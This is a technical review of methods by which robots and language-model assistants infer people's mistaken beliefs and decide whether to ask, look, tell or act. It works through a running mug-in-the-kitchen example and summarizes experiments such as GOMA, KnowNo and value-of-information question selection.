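Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, took the approach of fixing the rewards. They wanted to infer what a person believes about *dynamics*, meaning how actions change the environment. Their central assumption is that actions which look like mistakes may be close to optimal in the world as the person imagines it. They model the person's choices as

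π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T

where the sum runs over all available actions a′, T is what the person expects an action to do, V is the value of the situation that follows and γ discounts later rewards. Conventional methods set T to the real dynamics and solve for the reward R. Reddy and colleagues instead observe the person on training tasks where R is known, and search for the T that makes the observed actions most likely. They can then use this T to interpret what the person is trying to do on a new task.

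The robot needs more than one training task to learn what the person believes their actions do. If it knows only that the person is heading for a certain square, it can explain any action by supposing that they expect every action to take them straight there. Several tasks with different targets rule out this explanation, because the same beliefs about the effects of actions, T, have to explain the person's behaviour in all of them.

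In a simulated test on a grid of 49 squares, Reddy and colleagues scrambled a simulated user's controls, so that the button the user thought meant "left" might move them down. A standard method that assumed the user understood the buttons failed to learn the user's rewards, which represent what the user wanted. When the researchers first inferred the user's beliefs about the buttons and gave these to the same method, it recovered accurate rewards. A third method, which estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first. The researchers say their algorithm for inferring beliefs could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that this usually makes the beliefs too difficult to learn.

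In another experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often. Their actions would have been closer to optimal in a slower game, so the algorithm inferred that they were playing as if the game were slower than it was. An assistant then translated each key press into the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often, and their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

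This is good evidence that the inferred model was useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it. Someone who knows the true speed but reacts too slowly might play the same way. The researchers also acknowledge that people may plan with a simplified model even when they know the real one. The assistance also reduced the average speed by 30%, which could help a beginner whatever they believe.

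The method assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same while the robot learns them. This is reasonable for controls that someone still finds confusing after practice, but less so for the contents of a dishwasher.

### Goals stated under a mistaken model

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Goal Alignment* that people choose a goal for a robot by imagining what it will do with that goal, so someone who misunderstands the robot or the task can state an incomplete goal.

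In one example, a person asks a household robot for a cup of tea and tells it to fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good tea leaves and make the tea. The person doesn't know that the robot cannot climb ladders. If the robot ignored the plan and pursued only the stated goal, it would use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

The plan is still informative, even though the robot can't carry it out. The robot simulates it in the person's model, where climbing works, and obtains the end state S that the person expects. If G is the stated goal and G* is the full goal, then

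G ⊆ G* ⊆ S

The full goal contains at least the tea and at most everything that would be true at the end of the plan. The robot has to find out which of the extra facts the person cares about and which are side effects. It gives each fact f a weight of

exp(−β |C(plan) − C(f)|)

where C(plan) is the number of steps in the person's plan, C(f) is the number in the shortest plan that the person's model allows for tea plus f, and β expresses how reliably the person chooses short plans.

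The plan above has five steps. If the goal includes good leaves, the shortest plan also has five, so the weight is 1. If the goal includes having the ladder next to the cupboard, four steps are enough (fetch it, place it, take the poor leaves, make the tea), so with β = 1 the weight is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. But a goal that includes the robot climbing the ladder would also explain all five steps. The robot therefore cannot tell from the plan's length whether the person wants good tea or wants it to climb the ladder, so it has to ask.

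A general question such as "Are you sure you only need tea?" will probably fail because the person left out details they cannot imagine being different. Mechergui and Sreedharan instead have the robot ask about a single fact, as in "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" The robot stops asking when it has a plan that covers every fact the person has confirmed and every fact it has not yet asked about, or when the person insists on something the robot cannot achieve. In the tea example, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average and never more than 8.

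They also tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems with simulated users. In 13 of them, it asked no questions because the robot could achieve the entire end state that the user expected. This sensibly avoids the problem, though the robot still doesn't know which parts of that state the user wanted. In the other 12, it often asked many questions. One problem about planetary rovers required an average of 29.3 questions out of a possible 55, which is more than most people would answer about one task. Three problems about deliveries required between 9.8 and 10.8 out of 12.

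The method also assumes the robot already knows the person's model, but working out that model is much of the difficulty for a robot trying to discover whether someone is mistaken about the kitchen.

### Asking about what seemed unavoidable

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2026) relaxes this assumption. The robot needs only a set of models that the person might hold, and the set can be very broad. The method is designed to find goals that people don't mention because they expect the robot to achieve them anyway.

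Suppose a tourist asks a robot for a route to an art museum. They would also like to see the city centre, but don't mention it because they think every route goes through it. The robot's model includes the metro, so the robot can satisfy the request with a route that misses the city centre. Tulli and colleagues call a state that every successful route must pass through a *bottleneck*. The city centre is a bottleneck in the tourist's model but not in the robot's.

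The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each model the person might hold, test every state by giving it a penalty larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan from the start still has a positive value, there is a way round the state, so it is not a bottleneck.
2. Pool the bottlenecks from all the models. These are the candidates for unstated subgoals.
3. Find the largest sets of candidates that the robot can achieve together on the way to the stated goal.
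4. Ask about the candidates that the robot cannot achieve at all. For the remaining ones, choose the order that minimizes the expected number of questions.
5. Stop when the robot can achieve all the confirmed and remaining candidates together, or when it cannot achieve the confirmed ones.

Each question asks for a yes or no about one state. In simulated mazes with 64 squares, the robot asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 when it asked about every bottleneck. In a layout of four connected rooms, both approaches needed 3.2. On grids of 16 squares, it averaged 2.0 to 3.3 questions, compared with 3.7 to 4.8. These figures come from three runs per configuration, and some of the percentage savings in the paper do not match its own counts. The algorithm is also slow, taking more than five minutes per step on the 64-square grids with a 64-core server.

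Tulli and colleagues showed 54 people two robots' questions and a video of each robot at work, then asked which robot they would buy. One robot asked about everything, with 22 questions for a museum tour and 5 for an office coffee task. The other asked a single question about a bottleneck. Overall, 68.5% of participants preferred the second robot. The preference was clearer for the tour (20 of 28 people) than for the coffee task (17 of 26), where it was not statistically significant. The study shows that people like to be asked fewer questions, but it doesn't test whether the robot would discover their real wishes in an ordinary conversation.

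The paper's sample question can fail to separate what a person believes from what they want. The robot says that it cannot reach a subgoal and asks, "is this necessary?" A tourist may say that passing the port is necessary only because they think the ferry is the only way to the museum. Their answer is then as ambiguous as the original request. The robot could separate the two by asking, "If I could get you there without passing the port, would you still want to see the port?"

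### What each method assumes about the person

| Method | How the person is supposed to plan | Where this could fail in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward learning | Nearly optimally, with correct beliefs | They look for clean mugs on the wrong shelf |
| Reddy and colleagues | Nearly optimally for a known goal, under beliefs that stay the same | Somebody empties the dishwasher overnight |
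| Mechergui and Sreedharan | By choosing a fairly short plan for their full goal, in a model the robot knows | They take extra steps out of habit |
| Tulli and colleagues | By leaving out only the subgoals they think are unavoidable, in one of the models the robot considers | They forget to say that the mug should be clean |

The two methods that ask questions also assume that people answer truthfully and correctly, but Tulli and colleagues' own study gives some reason to doubt this. When participants chose answers to questions about the task, only 68.1% of their choices matched the best way to do it, and on questions about loading the coffee beans almost nobody chose the matching answer. The researchers take these errors as a sign of how much people's models differed from the robot's. If so, a mistaken belief can affect a person's answer as easily as it affects their request, and the robot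 should treat a yes or no as evidence of what the person wants, not proof.

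## Choosing which question to ask

A robot that has traced its uncertainty to the world state may still have several facts it could ask about. In the mug example, it could ask where the mug is or whether the hall lamp is on. The usual approach is to score each candidate question and ask the one with the highest score. The score can measure how much the answer would reduce the robot's uncertainty, improve the outcome of the task, or change the robot's plan. These measures can rank the same questions very differently. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the person always answers correctly.

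### Information gain

If b is the robot's present belief and b_y is its belief after hearing answer y to question q, the information gain is

IG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(y | q) H(b_y)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. An answer about the mug settles nothing about the lamp, and the reverse, so the mug question gains 0.971 bits and the lamp question 1 bit. A robot that maximizes information gain therefore asks about the lamp.

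For a yes-or-no question with reliable answers, the expected information gain equals the entropy of the answer, so it is highest when yes and no are equally likely. Choosing the question with the highest gain is sensible when the only doubt is which object the person means. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* gives each of N candidate objects a probability of 1/N and calculates which visual attribute would narrow them down fastest. Suppose two mugs are blue, two are white, and one of the four has a chipped rim. Asking about the colour gains 1 bit, while asking about the chip gains 0.811 bits. If the answer leaves more than one candidate, the system recalculates with the smaller set.

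*A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) uses the same score to pick which feature to ask about in an open question, such as "What is the object's material?" If no feature would reduce the uncertainty, the robot goes ahead with its prediction without asking.

Both methods avoid the lamp problem because they measure uncertainty only about something the task depends on. Removing the lamp from the robot's belief would work the same way for the mug. But then somebody has to decide in advance which facts matter, and some of the remaining facts may matter much more than others.

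### Value of information

*Value of information* puts the task into the score. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it for language-model agents that are unsure what a user wants, but the formulas work equally well for uncertainty about the world state:

V(b) = max Σ b(s) U(s, a), taking the best action a

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b)

NetVoI(q) = VoI(q) − c

Here U(s, a) is the utility of action a in world state s, and c is the penalty for asking a question. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value.

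If the robot acts without asking, its best choice is to try the dishwasher first. That choice has a 0.4 probability of being wrong, which would waste 60 seconds, so the robot loses 24 seconds on average. Trying the shelf first would lose 36. Asking where the mug is would save the robot those 24 seconds on average, or 19 after subtracting the 5 seconds it takes to ask. If the robot asked about the lamp instead, it would still try the dishwasher first and lose 24 seconds on average, so the question would only waste another 5 seconds.

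The answer also has to arrive before the robot makes its decision. A textbook section, *The Value of Information and Control*, defines the value of a fact as the extra utility from knowing it when making the decision. Once the robot has unloaded the dishwasher, the 24 seconds are no longer available.

Before subtracting any penalty for asking, the value of a reliable answer can be zero but never negative. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. If we plot each action's expected payoff against the robot's probability for the shelf, we get a straight line. The best available payoff at each probability is the highest of these lines, so its graph can bend only upwards. The robot's possible beliefs after the answer average out to its present belief, so the upward bend means that the best payoffs at those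 later beliefs average at least as much as the best payoff at the present one.

The proof holds only if the robot adapts its plan to the answer. A robot that always tried the dishwasher first would lose 24 seconds on average with or without the answer.

Information gain and value of information are more closely related than the mug example suggests. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) defines both by assigning a reward to the belief that remains after an observation and averaging over the possible observations. This average is the value of information when the reward is the payoff of the best action. When the reward is the negative of the entropy, maximizing the average maximizes information gain, so information gain is in effect the value of a question to a robot whose only task is to be certain.

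### Do the two scores lead to different results?

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared two ways of scoring clarifying questions in the same system, with a simulated user who asked ambiguous questions about general knowledge. The assistant listed five things the user might mean, generated five clarifying questions, predicted the user's replies, and then either asked the best question or answered. One version scored the questions by how much they would improve the answer, and the other by how much they would reduce entropy. Both subtracted a penalty for long messages.

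With Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, the version that used value of information reached a correctness score of 0.553 after an average of 5.6 questions. The version that used information gain never reached 0.54, although at some settings it asked as many as 9 questions. This difference is small, but the available range is also small, since an agent that saw the reference answer and rephrased it scored only 0.619. When the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, information gain scored slightly higher, 0.58 against 0.57, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation instead of 3.6. Using value of information therefore mainly saved the user time.

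The researchers also tried value of information on simulated cooking tasks, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, their assistant satisfied between 56% and 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions in these tasks, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. The experiment didn't test information gain, and its questions were about preferences, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would find a mug.

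Dong and colleagues found that value of information can do worse than simpler rules. In one test, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash played a guessing game in which a correct animal earned 1 point, a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, and each question deducted points. The researchers compared value of information with rules such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model was confident enough, and they tuned those rules for each size of deduction. At 0.05 points per question, value of information scored 5.01 and the best simple rule scored 3.65. At 0.10 points, value of information scored 1.38 and the best simple rule scored 2.28. At 0.20 points, value of information scored −0.96, which is worse than the zero it would have scored by asking nothing.

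An agent that calculated the value of its questions correctly would, on average, do no worse than one that asked nothing, so this agent must have overestimated that value. The formula depends on the agent's probabilities, which here came from a language model, and the researchers found that these were less accurate for medical diagnoses than for animals. A kitchen robot that was wrongly 99% sure of the dishwasher would instead undervalue the mug question, at 0.6 seconds, and not ask it.

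### Change of plan: how GOMA chooses what to say

Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment, or *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024), is a method for a robot and a person who work together but each see only part of the environment. The robot can ask for a fact, share one, or say nothing. GOMA scores a message by how far it would change someone's plan. Ying, Jha and colleagues use this as a substitute for the message's effect on the whole task, which they argue is hard to estimate directly.

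The method starts from nested beliefs. The robot maintains

- b_R, its own belief about the world state
- a set of guesses at b_H, the person's belief about the world state
- a probability for each goal the person might have

The robot considers what the person thinks about the kitchen, but not what the person thinks the robot thinks the person thinks. Ying and colleagues justify this limit with evidence that people rarely reason more deeply than this. The method also assumes either that the robot and the person share a goal, or that the robot is trying to help with the person's goal and the person knows it.

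GOMA divides the world state into sub-states s₁, s₂ and so on, such as the location of each object. A party's *knowledge* is the set of sub-states about which it is nearly certain:

K = { b(sₙ) : H(b(sₙ)) < H_max }

If H_max is 0.5 bits, a robot that is 60% sure the mug is in the dishwasher (0.971 bits of entropy) does not count as knowing where the mug is, but one that is 90% sure (0.469 bits) does. The robot can still be wrong about something it "knows" in this sense, because the definition requires only confidence.

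To predict the effect of a message, GOMA uses a *merge* operation. It copies one party's belief and replaces the part about sₙ with the other party's belief about sₙ. The result, written b⁺, is what the first party would believe after hearing and accepting the message. A planner then works out what that party would do before and after the merge. GOMA measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a new plan P and an old plan Q is

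KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log (P(a) / Q(a))

The divergence is zero if the two plans give every action the same probability, and large if the new plan relies on actions that were unlikely in the old one. The scores are

request sₙ: KL(π_R(a | b_R⁺, g_R) ‖ π_R(a | b_R, g_R)) − C

share sₙ: KL(E[π_H(a | b_H⁺, g_H)] ‖ E[π_H(a | b_H, g_H)]) − C

say nothing: 0

where π_R and π_H are the plans of the robot and the person, g_R and g_H are their goals, and C is the cost of communicating. The expectation E averages over the robot's guesses about what the person believes and wants. At each step of the task, GOMA works as follows:

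1. The robot updates its own belief from what it sees and from anything the person has said.
2. It updates the probabilities of the person's goals from their actions and messages.
3. For each guess at the person's belief, it samples a possible world state, works out what the person would have seen in it and updates the guess.
4. It plans for itself and for the person, first with their present beliefs and then again with each merge.
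5. It scores every fact that it knows and could share, and every fact that the person may know and that it could request.
6. It chooses the message with the highest score, or silence if every score is below zero. GPT-4 turns the choice into a sentence.

For the mug, suppose the robot's planner tries the dishwasher first with probability 0.9 while it is unsure, and picks the right place with probability 0.99 once it knows. The person said "from the shelf", so GOMA expects to hear "shelf". Hearing it would change the probability of trying the shelf first from 0.1 to 0.99, a divergence of 3.21 bits. The answer "dishwasher" would produce a divergence of only 0.10 bits. GOMA uses the answer that it expects from the person, but for a fair comparison with the other scores, one can average over both answers using the robot's own probabilities:

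0.4 × 3.21 + 0.6 × 0.10 ≈ 1.35 bits

The lamp question scores zero before any penalty for asking, because neither answer changes the plan. Change of plan and value of information therefore rank these two questions the same way.

GOMA is less suited to cases where the robot's and the person's beliefs contradict each other. Suppose the robot is 95% sure the mug is in the dishwasher and the person is sure it is on the shelf. Both count as knowing where the mug is, so the robot may either share its belief or ask for the person's. GOMA merges beliefs on the assumption that whoever receives a message accepts it. The scores therefore depend on whose plan would change more, not on who is more likely to be right. If the robot had misidentified the mug, sharing its belief would send the person to the wrong place, yet the resulting change of plan would count in favour of sharing.

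### GOMA's experiments

Ying and colleagues tested the method in two simulators. The first was Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, which they modified to put the robot and the person in separate rooms where they could not see each other's progress. Cooked food went cold, so finishing the burger long before the fries was a mistake. In this game, the robot's messages were about each cook's progress. A planning program played the person, and the researchers tested each of four recipes ten times.

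The team with GOMA took 46.76 steps on average and was 44.61% faster than one cook alone. The researchers also calculated a score that added up actions, messages and penalties for cold food, so lower was better. The team scored 58.06 with GOMA and 65.05 with a silent robot. With a robot that announced each finished subtask and regularly asked about the person's progress, it scored 72.0, which was worse than with the silent robot.

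The tests in VirtualHome, the household simulator, are closer to the mug example because the robot and the simulated person had to find objects. Each of the 25 scenarios, such as setting a table or loading a dishwasher, ran three times. The team with GOMA finished in 20.08 steps, 55.8% faster than the person alone. It also did better than teams with a silent robot, a robot that told the person about random objects, or CoELA, an agent built on a language model. In both simulators, the differences in speed and cost between GOMA and the alternatives were statistically significant.

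Twelve people then completed five trials each in VirtualHome, one alone and four with different assistants. GOMA again gave the greatest speedup and the lowest cost, and participants rated it best on all four questions, including whether its communication was useful. The robot that talked about random objects had done slightly better than a silent one with the simulated person. It did no better than silence with real people, who stopped paying attention to it, so a simulated partner that listens to everything will make an overly talkative robot look better than it is.

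These results support filtering messages by their relevance to the plan. They are weaker evidence for GOMA's particular score, because none of the alternatives chose messages by information gain or value of information. The experiments did not test asking and telling separately, so the robot's questions may have contributed little. In the paper's illustrated example from VirtualHome, the assistant sees the person opening the fridge and tells them that the plates are on the coffee table. Ying and colleagues have not tried the method on a physical robot.

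### How well language models choose their own questions

In 2024, Ying and colleagues concluded that language models struggled to communicate usefully in these settings. In the VirtualHome simulations, CoELA sent an average of 3.03 messages per task, all about its own part of the job. After being told to help find a fork, it might later report which cabinet the fork was in, but it did not mention objects the person was looking for. Participants thought GOMA understood their goal and CoELA did not, even though both inferred the goal by the same method.

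That was one agent design in one simulator, and later models have improved in some respects. Grand, Pepe and colleagues tested several of them on a version of Battleship in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025). A "captain" sees a partly revealed board of 64 squares and may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions and fire up to 40 shots. A "spotter" sees the whole board and answers. As with the mug, the questioner asks about a part of the world it cannot see.

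When the models chose their own questions, 18.5% of those from Llama 4 Scout and 14.6% of those from GPT-4o had no information gain. GPT-5 and the 42 human players rarely asked such questions. They also asked fewer questions, about 8 per game compared with more than 14 for the weaker models.

Grand and colleagues then had each model propose up to ten questions and asked the one with the highest information gain. This nearly eliminated the useless questions and raised the average gain by up to 0.227 bits per question. But the weaker models still fired at the wrong squares even with better answers, and their targeting scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.021 to 0.026.

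Their scores improved much more when the researchers also calculated which square was most likely to contain a ship, and whether a question would improve the next shot enough to be worth delaying it. Llama 4 Scout rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o from 0.450 to 0.782, both above GPT-5's unaided score of 0.716. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from better questions or better shots, perhaps because it already chose both well. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' proof would predict the failure of better questions alone, since an answer has no value to an agent that doesn't use it.

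In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' own tests, the more recent GPT-5.4 mini had a different problem. When it decided whether to ask, it asked very little, which made its answers substantially less correct. More reasoning did not help. Above the "low" reasoning setting, the model asked very few questions, and the researchers suggest that it used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to a request it had not clarified. They found similar trends in other reasoning models. However, the commercial models they tested were all small, inexpensive versions, so the largest models of 2026 may do better.

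### When a change of plan is a poor guide

The questions about the mug and the lamp are an easy test for a score based on plans, because only one of the answers changes the plan. Two other questions are harder tests.

Suppose a robot can reach the kitchen through the hall or the dining room. The hall takes 20 seconds if its door is open and 22 if it is closed, while the dining room always takes 21. The robot gives a closed door a probability of 0.4, so it plans to use the hall. If it learned that the door was closed, it would go through the dining room instead and save one second. Knowing whether the door is closed would therefore save 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 seconds on average.

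Second, there is a 5% chance that the mug's handle is cracked. Lifting the mug by a cracked handle would break it, which the household considers as bad as a delay of 1,500 seconds. The robot could hold the mug by its body instead, but would first need 100 seconds to move other dishes out of the way. Without more information it uses the handle, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,500 = 75 seconds. If it could ask, it would move the dishes only when the handle was cracked, which would take 5 seconds on average. The answer would change only how the robot grips the mug, but it is worth 75 − 5 = 70 seconds.

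Suppose the planner again takes the better-looking option with probability 0.9 while unsure and 0.99 once it knows.

| Question | Information gain | Average change of plan | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the mug? | 0.971 bits | 1.35 bits | 24 seconds |
| Is the hall lamp on? | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 seconds |
| Is the hall door closed? | 0.971 bits | 1.35 bits | 0.4 seconds |
| Is the handle cracked? | 0.286 bits | 0.26 bits | 70 seconds |

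The questions about the mug and the door have the same information gain and the same change-of-plan score, but one answer is 60 times as valuable as the other. The question about the handle is the most valuable, although it has the lowest information gain and a much lower change-of-plan score than the question about the door.

A better planner would reduce this problem by choosing almost at random between two routes that differ by a second, so learning about the door would change its probabilities less. But the divergence would still level off once the new plan was nearly certain, however much harm the change of plan prevented.

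The divergence also depends on how strongly the planner favors its top choice. If it chose the dishwasher with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9 while unsure, hearing "shelf" would score 6.5 bits instead of 3.2, even though the kitchen is the same. If it gave the shelf zero probability, the score would be infinite. This makes the communication cost C hard to set, because the robot has to subtract it from a number of bits. Value of information avoids this problem because both quantities are in seconds.

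A plan score is more reliable as a filter. If no possible answer would change what the robot does, the question has no value and the robot can safely discard it. GOMA's version needs some care even as a filter, because it compares only the probabilities of the next action. If the robot and the person are in the living room, and the shelf and the dishwasher are both in the kitchen, the robot's next action may be to go to the kitchen whichever answer it gets. The mug question then scores zero until the robot reaches the kitchen, when the person may be out of earshot.

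### Why several questions are harder than one

The value of information is simple to calculate for one question about one mug. It is harder to calculate when the robot may ask several questions, because the value of the first answer depends on what the robot would ask next. For each possible answer, the robot has to consider every further question, every answer to that question and the best action at the end.

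Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant looks only one question ahead. With five candidate questions and five possible meanings, it must simulate 25 replies before each decision. Looking two questions ahead in the same way would take 625 simulated exchanges, and looking three ahead would take 15,625.

Krause and Guestrin proved that choosing the best set of observations by value of information is NP^PP-hard, so faster computers would not remove the problem. Computer scientists believe NP^PP-hard problems are far harder than NP-complete ones. Choosing the best set is this hard even in some models where ordinary probability calculations are fast. In a still simpler kind of model, evaluating the score is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Krause and Guestrin give efficient exact methods for chains, such as a series of temperature readings from one sensor, where each variable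 depends directly only on its neighbours, but the facts about a kitchen rarely have this structure.

Most systems therefore look only one question ahead, including the agents of Dong, Grand, Nguyen-Hien and their colleagues. This shortcut can miss a useful pair of questions. Suppose the person doesn't know where the mug is but knows what happened this morning. The mug is on the shelf only if the dishwasher had finished by ten and the person's flatmate was home to unload it. These two conditions are independent and each has probability 0.5, so the mug is on the shelf with probability 0.25. Trying the dishwasher first loses 0.25 × 60 = 15 seconds on average.

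If the robot asks only whether the dishwasher had finished, a no tells it where to look. A yes raises the probability of the shelf to 0.5, and the robot then loses 30 seconds on average wherever it looks first. The average loss over both answers is still 15 seconds, so the question appears to be worth nothing. The question about the flatmate also has no value when asked alone. Yet the two answers together would save all 15 seconds. If the robot asked the second question only after a yes to the first, the questions would take 7.5 seconds on average, and the robot would save 7.5 seconds overall. A robot that looks only one question ahead would miss this saving, because neither question appears worth asking first.

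Information gain does better in this case. The first answer reduces the entropy of the mug's location from 0.811 bits to an average of 0.5, so the question scores above zero even though its answer does not yet improve the robot's choice. If a question never adds more information after other questions than it would have added before them, choosing greedily, by asking the most informative question each time, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain for the same number of questions. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) applies this result to sensor placement. Value of information doesn't meet this condition, because the question about the flatmate has no value before the question about the dishwasher is asked, but has a value of 30 seconds once the answer to that question is yes.

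## Deciding whether to ask, look again, tell or act

Even the best available question may not be worth asking. A robot that is unsure where a mug is can ask the person, but it can also look for itself, tell the person its best guess, or act on that guess. The choice depends on how disruptive an interruption would be, how bad a mistake would be and whether the robot could undo it, whether a sensor could locate the mug, and whether the robot or the person is more likely to be right about where it is.

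### Four options for the mug

The mug question was worth 24 seconds, assuming the person always answered correctly. But in a disagreement, the person may be wrong about the fact the robot would ask about. If the person is right with probability r and the robot follows the answer, asking loses 5 + 60(1 − r) seconds on average, while going straight to the dishwasher loses 24. Asking is better only if r is above about 0.68. At r = 0.8, it loses 17 seconds.

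This calculation treats the person's answer as new evidence. The robot has already taken the words "from the shelf" into account, so it learns very little if the person only repeats that the mug is on the shelf. It learns more if they add that they put the mug there ten minutes ago.

If the shelf is in view, looking is better still. A camera check that takes 2 seconds and is right 95% of the time loses 2 + 0.05 × 60 = 5 seconds on average. But if the robot needs a separate 30-second trip to look, it loses 33 seconds and should ask instead. The table compares these cases with two others, including one where the person is on the phone and an interruption is as bad as a 30-second delay.

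| Situation | Act | Look first | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shelf is in view | 24 | 5 | 17 | Look |
| Looking requires a separate trip | 24 | 33 | 17 | Ask |
| Looking requires a trip and the person is on the phone | 24 | 33 | 42 | Act |
| The shelf is in view, but the robot saw a flatmate put the mug in the dishwasher | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.2 | Act, and tell |

(Average loss in seconds.)

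In the last row, the robot is 98% sure the mug is in the dishwasher. Neither a glance at the shelf nor an answer from someone who is right 80% of the time would change its plan, so both would waste time. But the person still believes the mug is on the shelf, so the robot should say "Your mug is in the dishwasher" as it sets off, which takes it almost no time. Otherwise the person may go to the shelf or call the robot back when they see it drive past. Telling them also lets them object if they know something the robot doesn't.

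Telling makes sense when the robot has good evidence and the person does not. GOMA's score for sharing a fact does not include this condition. A robot that last saw the mug yesterday may be as confident as one that saw it five minutes ago, but the robot with the older sighting should ask or look again before it corrects anyone.

The decision also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a question takes 5 seconds and the answer is reliable, asking is worthwhile whenever the probability of a mistake times the resulting loss exceeds 5 seconds. That means a probability above 8.3% for a wrong search that wastes 60 seconds, and above 0.33% for breaking the mug, which counts as a loss of 1,500 seconds. The robot can recover from a wrong search by trying the other place, but it can't repair a broken mug, so it should ask about much smaller doubts before an action it can't reverse.

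### Looking again at what the robot has already seen

A robot doesn't always need to move to get a better look, because it may have useful images in storage. Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026), in *Remember with Confidence*, use such images to correct a robot's memory. They start from an existing system called DAAAM, which builds a three-dimensional map of the objects a robot passes and attaches a description of each, written by a vision-language model. DAAAM treats these descriptions as true, even if the model saw the object from far away or behind a fence. The extended version, UQ-DAAAM, looks for doubtful descriptions as follows:

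1. It selects three recorded images of the object, and the model describes the object in each.
2. It converts each description into a vector of length 1, so that descriptions with similar meanings point in similar directions. It then multiplies the vector by γ = exp(α(1 − p)), where p is the average probability the model gave to the words it used and α is a setting. A less confident description gets a longer vector.
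3. It computes the uncertainty score u = log det(ZᵀZ + λI), where the columns of Z are the weighted vectors, I is the identity matrix and λ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable.
4. If u exceeds a threshold, it adds up to two more recorded images, beginning with the one that shows the object largest and closest to the centre, and recalculates u.
5. A language model merges the descriptions. It prefers the later views when they conflict with the first three. If only the first three disagree, it keeps the alternatives, as in "white or gray".

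The determinant in the third step measures the squared volume that the vectors span, which is small when they point in nearly the same direction. With two descriptions at full confidence and λ close to zero, it equals 1 − c², where c is their similarity. For two nearly identical descriptions with c = 0.95, the score is log 0.0975, or about −2.33. For two very different ones with c = 0.30, it is log 0.91, or about −0.09.

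A new description lowers the score only if its overlap with the earlier ones exceeds γ² − 1 (ignoring λ). The overlap can range from 0 to γ². If the model gave the new description's words an average probability of 0.8 and α is 1, γ² is about 1.49, so the overlap must exceed about 0.49. If the model was completely confident, γ² is 1 and almost any overlap lowers the score.

Ideally, the system would add the image expected to reduce uncertainty the most, but calculating this would require the model to describe every candidate, so the system uses image quality instead. The paper proves that a better image is at least as likely as a worse one to lower the uncertainty score, assuming that better images tend to produce more confident and consistent descriptions. The proof doesn't cover whether the descriptions are true.

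The tests used outdoor recordings from a university campus, with 18,298 objects. UQ-DAAAM flagged 6,324 objects as uncertain and added an average of 1.32 images for each. With a limit of two extra images per object, 92.3% of the flagged objects fell below the uncertainty threshold. The rate was 34.2% when the same number of extra images went to the objects with the poorest views, and 5.6% when they were assigned at random. The comparison gives UQ-DAAAM an advantage, because the other two methods used many of their images on objects that it had not flagged. Infobae, a news site, wrongly applied the 92% to all objects around the robot.

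A better test is whether the corrected memory helps GPT-5-mini answer questions about what the robot saw, where and when. Accuracy on what the robot saw rose from 0.711 to 0.761. With the best of four other uncertainty scores, it was 0.743, so most of the accuracy gain doesn't depend on this particular formula. The average error in position fell from 41.75 to 37.84 metres, but on the longest recordings it rose from 53.47 to 58.94 metres.

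In one success, clearer images corrected the first descriptions of a chimney, which had included a security camera and a squirrel. In one failure, a sharper image of a bicycle rack led the model to describe a phone booth with a sliding glass door, yet the score still fell slightly, from 0.891 to 0.822. Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone warn that several views may support the same mistake.

If the robot mistook another blue mug for the person's own, every recorded image may produce the same accurate description of a blue mug, so the system would find nothing to correct. Recorded images also cannot show that somebody has since moved the mug. In either case, the robot needs to look again or get information from the person.

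### A calibrated cut-off for asking

When looking again won't settle the matter, the robot needs a rule for how much doubt justifies a question. It could ask whenever a language model gives its preferred option a probability below, say, 0.8, but these probabilities are often wrong. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets the cut-off from past cases where the right answer is known. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots in a system called KnowNo.

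KnowNo has a language model propose four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It then presents them as a multiple-choice question and records the probability that the model gives to each letter. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on their length. The system sets and uses the cut-off as follows:

1. Collect N past scenarios, and label the correct option in each.
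2. For each scenario, compute κ = 1 − f, where f is the model's score for the correct option. A high κ means that the model thought the correct option unlikely.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε. Sort the values of κ from lowest to highest and let q be the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option with a score of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the person.

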